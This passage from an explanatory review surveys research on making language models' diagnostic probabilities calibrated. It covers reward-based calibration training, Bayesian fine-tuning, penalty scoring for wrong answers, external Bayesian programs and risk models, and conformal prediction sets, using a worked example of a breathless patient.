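RLCR's guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. For a problem the model has probability $p$ of solving, the highest expected reward is $p^2$, earned when its stated confidence equals $p$. Raising $p$ from 10% to 20%, with confidence matched to it, therefore adds only 0.03. If $p$ stays at 10%, lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 10% adds 0.64. On hard problems, the model may therefore learn to lower its confidence long before it learns to solve more of them.

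The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B solved around 90% of the MATH-500 problems whether it was trained with RLCR or with ordinary correctness training. On the much harder 2024 AIME competition, it solved 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with ordinary training. Ma and colleagues' own explanation is that improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence require conflicting changes to the model's parameters.

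The DCPO method rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target combines the correctness of that particular answer with the success rate of eight attempts at the same problem. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so the gain is mainly in accuracy. Without this separation of rewards, DCPO's calibration error doubled to 0.258.

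The confidence reward in DCPO uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. This weakness isn't visible in these averages. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of attempts and can't tell which attempts succeeded. With an equal mix, the target is 85% after a correct answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model then minimizes its average distance by stating 85% confidence, not 70%. With squared distance, the best confidence to state would be 70%.

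All of this work used questions whose answers a program can check, but a program can check few diagnoses. Both methods also train the model to give one answer and its confidence in that answer. If it answers pneumonia, it doesn't estimate the risk of an embolism unless developers also train it on questions about each disease.

### Imitating a Bayesian model

A different kind of training gives the model examples of good reasoning under uncertainty. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a simple task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. After each round, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stay hidden, but there are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can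 use Bayes' theorem to calculate the exact probability of each.

This program recommended the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. Gemma 2 9B did so 37% of the time, barely above chance, and did not improve between the first round and the last. Fine-tuning Gemma on the user's true choices raised its accuracy to 61%, while fine-tuning it on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which included many wrong guesses in early rounds, raised it to 76%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

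Models learn more from the program's guesses than from correct answers, probably in part because the guesses are more consistent. After one round, two users may have made identical choices but want different flights next. Training on the correct answers then gives the model conflicting targets for the same evidence, while the program recommends the same flight to both users. Confirmed diagnoses have this problem too, since two patients with identical notes can have different diseases.

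The skill carried over to hotel recommendations, where the Bayesian-trained Gemma was right 66% of the time, against 37% for the original. On a shopping task with real products, it was right 73% of the time, against 54%. The model's stated beliefs about users also improved, though the training examples contained only recommendations. But Qiu and colleagues measured how often recommendations were right, not whether probabilities matched frequencies, so the results are evidence of better updating and only indirect evidence of better calibration.

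For medicine, the teacher could be a probability model of diseases and symptoms, like those a paediatric specialist built for infant colic and fever. The language model would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined how the training had changed these same models internally. Probes of Gemma's middle layers could recover the program's probabilities for a user's preferences fairly well after Bayesian training, less well after training on true choices, and hardly at all in the original model.

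They then tested whether the model used this information. They mixed into its activations a pattern typical of users with a strong preference, for example for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The score gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77, while the model trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. Random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

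The researchers also calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs that the probes had read. For the Bayesian-trained model, this matched the ideal program's recommendation in 86% of cases, barely more than the 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the other model, it matched in 78% of cases, against 69% for the model's own recommendations, so that model encoded useful information that its recommendations did not fully use.

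This is among the best evidence for a distribution in the strong sense, because the model both encodes weights and partly relies on them. The evidence is limited, though, because changing a single layer at a single token had no effect, so the researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens at once. The beliefs also concern four preferences in an artificial task, which is very different from a list of possible diagnoses.

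### Recognizing that a diagnosis is uncertain

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfiDx, a set of models made for real clinical notes. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with 70 billion parameters on 17,057 notes about heart, liver and hormonal diseases. The training examples included formal diagnostic criteria so that the models would learn to name a diagnosis, explain it, and flag notes without enough evidence for one.

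The original models were very poor at recognizing uncertain cases, scoring at most 0.057. After training, they scored between 0.594 and 0.658. Their average scores fell to 0.497 on notes from another institution and 0.471 on diseases absent from the training data, still far above the original models' scores. Experts who used ConfiDx were 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty than experts who worked alone.

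This kind of flag doesn't give a probability. Suppose the breathless patient has not had a scan, so the notes can't meet the criteria for an embolism. The diagnosis is uncertain whether its probability is 5% or 90%, but a doctor would treat those two patients very differently. ConfiDx can identify the missing evidence, but the doctor still needs an estimate of risk to decide whether to look for it. The trained models also remained weak at diagnosis itself. They correctly identified the unseen diseases in fewer than 30% of cases.

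### Scoring that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Developers choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that most popular benchmarks reward guessing, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores zero. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

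Calibration alone doesn't prevent such errors. A base model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1 in 365. That is perfectly calibrated, but whatever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. The model also has to learn when to withhold an answer.

The remedy is to subtract points for errors, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did when they tested whether models act on their confidence. Their formula gives the confidence threshold for a chosen penalty. Turned round, it gives the penalty for a chosen threshold $t$, which is $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

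$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. For the breathless patient, "pneumonia" at 50% would score −1 on average, though under accuracy-only scoring it would be the best response.

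Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, so that a model can adapt to the stakes. They tested this with four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,326 factual questions. They used one method of reducing errors, in which each model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

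The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores when they answered normally, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment supports the claim that scoring rules change which methods look attractive. It did not include training a model under the new rules, so it can't show how much calibration would improve.

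A doctor can use the same idea by putting a threshold in the prompt, but this is useful only if the model follows thresholds well. These four models did not, as their negative scores show.

### An inner estimate or a new skill

Training could improve stated confidence in two ways. The model might learn to report an estimate it already had, or it might learn a new way to predict how often answers like its own are right. The reward doesn't show which of these happened, because it depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. A modified form of Herrmann and Levinstein's objection to probes therefore applies, since the model may have learned a calculation that it uses only to produce the stated confidence.

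*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B either to state accurate probabilities or to make good decisions, and measured both abilities. In one of the three tasks, the model read simulated clinical notes, estimated the probability of a respiratory infection, and decided whether to send the patient for further evaluation, given how serious each kind of error would be. The simulated patients came from a known causal model, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

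They divided the loss from bad decisions into the part due to wrong beliefs and the part due to decisions that don't follow from the stated beliefs. Suppose a missed infection loses 8 points and an unnecessary evaluation loses 2, so evaluation is the better choice when the probability of infection is above 20%. The true probability is 30%, but the model states 10%. Acting on 10% would mean no evaluation, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, while evaluation would have an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. The wrong belief therefore accounts for a loss of 1 point. If the model states 10% but recommends evaluation, it avoids that loss, which suggests that it based the decision on something other than the stated number.

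Training on probabilities made the stated probabilities more accurate on all three tasks, but decisions in separate conversations improved much less. Training on decisions improved the decisions but helped the stated probabilities only slightly. If both outputs came from a single inner estimate, and training had mainly improved that estimate, each kind of training should have helped the other output more. The results suggest that stating probabilities and making decisions are partly separate skills. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

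Training a model on probability estimates and decisions together improved both. Even without this training, Qwen made better decisions when it first stated its probability and then chose in the same conversation. A doctor who wants a recommendation that fits the stated risk should therefore ask for the risk first, though this won't correct a wrong estimate.

In the flight experiments, by contrast, training on a Bayesian program's recommendations improved the model's internal beliefs, its recommendations and its stated beliefs together. Probes found almost no trace of the internal beliefs in the original model, so training seems to have created an internal estimate as well as the ability to use it. Tsvilodub and colleagues relate their findings to the view that fine-tuning mostly changes how models express what they already encode, but that view fits poorly with their own probes of the original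 model.

For diagnoses, the answer may lie in between, because models already encode a lot of information about diseases before calibration training. Researchers could probe a model for its probability of embolism before and after this training, then shift the encoded value and see whether the stated risk and the recommendation change. If only the stated risk changes, the training has given the doctor a better number without changing how the model arrives at its recommendation.

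## Building the distribution outside the model

A doctor who doesn't trust a language model's probabilities can still use the model to turn a patient's story into a list of findings. A separate program stores the probability of each diagnosis and updates it using those findings. Anyone can inspect the program's figures and replace a wrong one without retraining the model.

After the positive test, the breathless patient's probabilities were about 29% for pneumonia, 53% for embolism and 18% for heart failure. Suppose the language model now finds a fever in the notes. The program multiplies each probability by how often that disease causes a fever (again with invented figures), then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

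| Diagnosis | Before | Share with fever | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 29.4% | 0.8 | 0.235 | 66% |
| Embolism | 52.9% | 0.2 | 0.106 | 30% |
| Heart failure | 17.6% | 0.1 | 0.018 | 5% |

Suppose the notes also mention chills, and the program's table has the same three shares for chills as for fever. If the program treats the two findings as independent, it multiplies again and gets 89%, 10% and 1%. But if these patients have chills exactly when they have a fever, the chills add no information and embolism should stay at 30%. The program puts it at 10% because it has counted the same evidence twice.

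### Leaving only the reading to the language model

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, built a system much like this example. The language model asks the patient questions and converts each answer into a finding with a confidence label such as "likely", so that "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a definite yes. The model has no access to the probabilities. A separate program updates them, treating findings as independent given the disease. The program gives a diagnosis once the probability of one disease passes a threshold that the hospital can choose, and gives none if this doesn't happen within a fixed number of questions. The system as a whole has a distribution in the strong sense, because it stores a weight for each disease and acts on the weights, but the language model does not store them.

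MoBayes did better with simulated patients than leading language models working alone. In one test, the program's priors and likelihoods came from about a million synthetic records in the same dataset as the test patients, so they probably fitted those patients better than any hospital's table would. In a second, more informative test, the researchers had a language model fill in the whole table, and the program using that table still did better than the same model acting as the doctor. The model evidently had useful medical knowledge that it combined poorly during a conversation.

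Instead of a table, the program can be a risk model trained on real patients. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, did this for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B extracts findings from the notes, such as temperature, white cell count and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. A simple check deletes impossible values, and XGBoost estimates the risk. A doctor can compare every extracted value with the notes. Gao and colleagues' embedding classifier also used XGBoost, but it worked from activations, which a doctor can't read.

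The researchers trained the risk model on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, then tested the system on other children from Regensburg and on children from a hospital in Düsseldorf:

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Children tested | 202 | 301 |
| Share with appendicitis | 43% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| ECE after correction | 0.039 | 0.026 |

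The system ranked the Regensburg children's risk almost perfectly but greatly overstated it. The best-fitting correction turns an estimate of 50% into about 5%. In Düsseldorf the estimates were about right on average but too extreme, and the best-fitting correction turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 17%. Calibration error was lower in Düsseldorf because high estimates suited a hospital where three quarters of the children had appendicitis, not because the model worked better there. Each hospital needed its own correction, and the corrected figures are optimistic because Bateni and Abdolali fitted and tested each correction on the same children.

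In Düsseldorf the system missed 15 of 230 cases of appendicitis, compared with 57 for Llama and 78 for GPT-5.5 when they made the diagnosis themselves. But it wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 43 of the 71 children without it, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 66% for the system and 76% for GPT-5.5, so the system missed fewer cases largely because it diagnosed appendicitis more readily. The notes were also easier to read than real ones, since a language model had written them from tables. The extracted findings include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives.

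### Asking a language model for the table

Many hospitals lack a large set of labelled patient data for a given problem, so a language model may have to supply the probabilities. A Bayesian network organizes them using a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. With an arrow from fever to chills, the network would store how often chills occur with and without a fever, and would no longer count the two as independent evidence.

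In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took the diagrams of 80 published Bayesian networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance, and asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to fill in the probabilities. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote probabilities that were closer to the published ones than equal probabilities were. Token probabilities were further from the published ones than random numbers were. Asking about each possible value separately and rescaling the answers usually worked better than asking for a whole distribution at once.

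Being closer than equal probabilities is a low standard for medicine, as Nafar and colleagues acknowledge. They also used the model's estimate as a starting point and corrected it with data. If the model's estimate is $q$, and $c$ of $n$ observed patients have the finding, the combined estimate is

$$p=\frac{\alpha q+c}{\alpha+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of imaginary patients that the model's estimate counts for. Suppose the model puts fever at 80% in pneumonia, $\alpha$ is 10, and 12 of a hospital's first 20 pneumonia patients have a fever. The estimate becomes (8 + 12)/30, or 67%. If 120 of the first 200 have one, it becomes 61%, and the model's opinion hardly matters any more.

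Networks built from GPT-4o's estimates and three cases were better than networks built from 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the data alone gave the best networks. The cases were ideal because the researchers generated them from the published networks, whereas a hospital's first 20 patients may be unusual. Since the networks were public, some of their numbers may also have been in the models' training data.

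### A language model as a simulator of patients

A language model can also supply likelihoods without stating any numbers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models invent case descriptions for each possible diagnosis and compared them with the real patient's description. A diagnosis becomes more probable the more often its invented descriptions resemble the real one.

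With the breathless patient's pre-test probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, a simple version would generate 500 descriptions of pneumonia, 200 of embolism and 300 of heart failure. A separate model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program keeps the descriptions whose embeddings are close to the patient's. If it keeps 40, 60 and 20, the probabilities become 33%, 50% and 17%. The full method repeats this with an increasingly strict definition of "close". The method doesn't need to assume that findings are independent, because a description of pneumonia that mentions fever will often mention chills too.

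The researchers tested the method with six open models of seven or eight billion parameters on published case reports, each belonging to one of seven groups of diagnoses. The method was right 96% of the time on average, while the same models answering directly were right about half the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with at least 0.16 for the models' own confidence.

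Much of this success may come from the embeddings. Sharma and colleagues also tried a much simpler program that compared each patient's embedding with the average embedding for each diagnosis, then applied temperature scaling. In a test with one of the six models, this program had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.017 for the simulator. The simulator's advantages are that it needs no labelled patients for calibration and lets a doctor set the prior. In a test with three mouth conditions, the researchers gave a wrong diagnosis a prior of 71% and the right one 14%, and the probability of the right one still rose to 94% on average. The descriptions therefore multiplied its odds by nearly 100, which few findings in a breathless patient could do.

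Every time the simulator was wrong about these mouth conditions, it mistook cancer for a mucocele, a harmless swelling, and it gave the mucocele an average probability of 89%. If the language model's idea of a disease is biased and the embedding doesn't reveal the bias, the calculation turns that bias into a confident error.

### Correcting for prevalence

A hospital can adjust an explicit prior when disease rates change. Suppose that in winter 70% of breathless patients have pneumonia, 10% have an embolism and 20% have heart failure. If each disease still causes the same findings equally often, the program can multiply each disease's final probability by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. The patient with a positive test and a fever then has an 84% probability of pneumonia, 13% of embolism and 3% of heart failure, instead of 66%, 30% and 5%.

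*LAVA* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) used prevalence differently, to estimate causes of death from interviews with relatives in places where few people die under a doctor's care. GPT-5 ranked up to five possible causes for each death and gave each one high, medium or low confidence. The researchers then assigned a fixed weight to each rank and spread the remaining probability over the other causes according to how common they were in a set of labelled deaths. They chose the weights so that the average prediction matched the mix of causes in that set as closely as possible.

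They tested this on each of six sites, using labelled deaths only from the other five. For adults, the accuracy of the estimated share of deaths from each cause rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on average, where 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.71 to 0.83 in Mexico City but fell from 0.58 to 0.53 in Pemba, Tanzania. A likely reason is that people in Pemba die of a different mix of causes, so the correction pulled the estimates towards the wrong mix. This accuracy score covers only each cause's share of all deaths. GPT-5's first choice was right for 48.6% of adults both before and after the correction, and accurate shares don't show that a 30% probability for one person is calibrated.

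### Choosing the next question

With an explicit distribution, a program can also calculate which question would reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure is expected information gain. If $\theta$ is the diagnosis, $y$ is the answer to question $x$, and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H[p(y)]-\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H[p(y\mid\theta)]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is what would remain if the doctor knew the diagnosis. Suppose half of the patients with each of the three diseases feel tired. The answer to "Are you tired?" then has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss, whether or not the doctor knows the diagnosis, so asking it gains no information about the diagnosis. Suppose also that one calf is swollen in 5% of patients with pneumonia, 50% with an embolism and 10% with heart failure. For the patient at 66% for pneumonia, 30% for an embolism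 and 5% for heart failure, the answer has an entropy of 0.69 bits, of which 0.51 would remain. Asking about the calf therefore gains 0.19 bits, even though its answer is easier to guess than the answer about tiredness.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to the game of 20 questions. At each turn, the language model proposes things the player might be thinking of, such as animals, and the program removes those that contradict the player's earlier answers. The model then suggests questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining possibility. The program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

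GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when it chose its own questions and 93 with BED-LLM. Without the step that removes contradicted animals, it identified 25. When GPT-4o judged for itself which of the suggested questions was most informative, it identified 70. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

BED-LLM would need two changes before a doctor could use it. It gives every remaining possibility the same weight, which would make a rare disease as probable as pneumonia. It also removes a possibility if one answer is too unlikely under it, although few symptoms rule out a disease. MoBayes uses the same measure but avoids both problems, because its probabilities are unequal and never depend on a single cut-off. Neither system accounts for harm when it chooses a question. Either could choose a question that separates pneumonia from heart failure over one that would detect an embolism, even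 if missing the embolism would be far worse.

### When the diagnosis is not on the list

The designs get their numbers from different places, and they also differ in what happens when the patient has a condition that the program doesn't include:

| Design | Source of the prior | Source of the likelihoods | Condition not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesmen and colleagues | Patient records or a language model | Same as the prior | No diagnosis if none passes the threshold |
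| Bateni and Abdolali | Mix of cases in the training data | None stored; the risk model learns risk directly | Counts as "no appendicitis" |
| Nafar and colleagues | A language model, with or without data | Same as the prior | Impossible unless the network includes it |
| Sharma and colleagues | A doctor, or equal weights | Descriptions by a language model | Probability spreads over wrong diagnoses |
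| Chen and colleagues | Labelled deaths at other sites | None stored; GPT-5 ranks the causes | Probability goes to listed causes |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Equal weights | A language model | The model can propose it later |

When Sharma and colleagues tested their simulator on patients whose complaints were unrelated to any of six diseases, it gave each disease nearly the same probability. An even spread like this is a useful warning that the patient may have none of the six. But the probabilities still add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for any other explanation, so a doctor has to recognize the warning.

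A better solution is to reserve some probability for "something else". *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models gather clinical evidence, does this by adding "other" to a fixed list of 8 to 12 diagnoses. Suppose the doctor reserves 10% for other conditions and then notices that the patient's lips are swollen, a sign of a severe allergic reaction. If swollen lips occur in 1% of patients with each listed disease and 20% of patients with something else, the probability of something else rises from 10% to 69%. Without the reserved share, the probabilities would stay the same, because swollen lips are equally unlikely with all three diseases. But "something else" covers hundreds of conditions, so the 20% is little more than a guess.

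A program can also add diagnoses while it runs. *MedClarify* (2026), a system that asks patients follow-up questions, gives each new diagnosis the average probability of those already on the list. A fourth diagnosis for the breathless patient would start at 25% after rescaling, even if the condition is rare. Its true prevalence would be a better starting point.

### Conformal prediction

All of these methods can give wrong probabilities. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, even if the probabilities used to build the set are poor.

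Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses. It records the probability that its program gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, then sorts these from highest to lowest. If the 90th value is 25%, every future set will include all diagnoses with a probability of at least 25%. The breathless patient with 66%, 30% and 5% gets the set "pneumonia or embolism". If a new patient resembles the other 99, the probability given to that patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which guarantees at least a 90% chance that the set includes the correct diagnosis. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to probes, notes that a set with several members indicates uncertainty, while an empty set means the case is too unusual to classify.

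Poor probabilities lead to larger sets, which help the doctor less. The guarantee is also only an average over patients. If 10% of patients have an embolism, a method could leave embolism out of every set and still reach 90%, as long as every other patient's set contained the correct diagnosis. Hospitals can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each disease, but then they need enough confirmed cases of each. A set also can't contain a diagnosis that isn't on the list. The correct diagnosis was missing from the options in 18 of the 70 rheumatology cases described earlier, so no set of listed diseases could have covered more than 74% of them.

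The assumption that new patients resemble the old ones often fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conventional risk models for kidney disease with a target of 90% for coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer. Coverage fell from 97% on the original data to 22% on patients from a different source. Some of the models almost always returned a single answer for these patients, so a small set did not indicate reliability. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of Covid-19 data, coverage was mostly near 90% at first but later ranged from 12% to 100%.

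A language model can change even when the patients stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested models under settings different from those used to choose the threshold. With a target of 70%, coverage for the smallest of three models fell to about 60% in the worst case, while the two larger models stayed close to the target or above it. A hospital should therefore recheck its thresholds after every update. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the problem of changing questions by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones.

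### Whether reasoning models still need this structure

Filbry and colleagues found that their reasoning models played 20 questions about as well without BED-LLM as with it, and they suggest that models that can run code may no longer need outside programs to update their beliefs. That is convincing for the arithmetic, but the update also requires knowing facts such as how often an embolism causes a fever, and skill at reasoning may not help much with that. In Nafar and colleagues' test, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 estimated such numbers less accurately than their non-reasoning counterparts. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital could find that out only by comparing their estimates with data from its own patients.

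A stored table also gives every doctor the same figure until someone corrects it, while a model's own estimates can change between conversations. A reasoning model could combine both approaches by writing the table once and then using it for every patient. MoBayes succeeded with a table from a language model, which suggests that this is worth doing, although its patients were simulated and its models were older than GPT-6.
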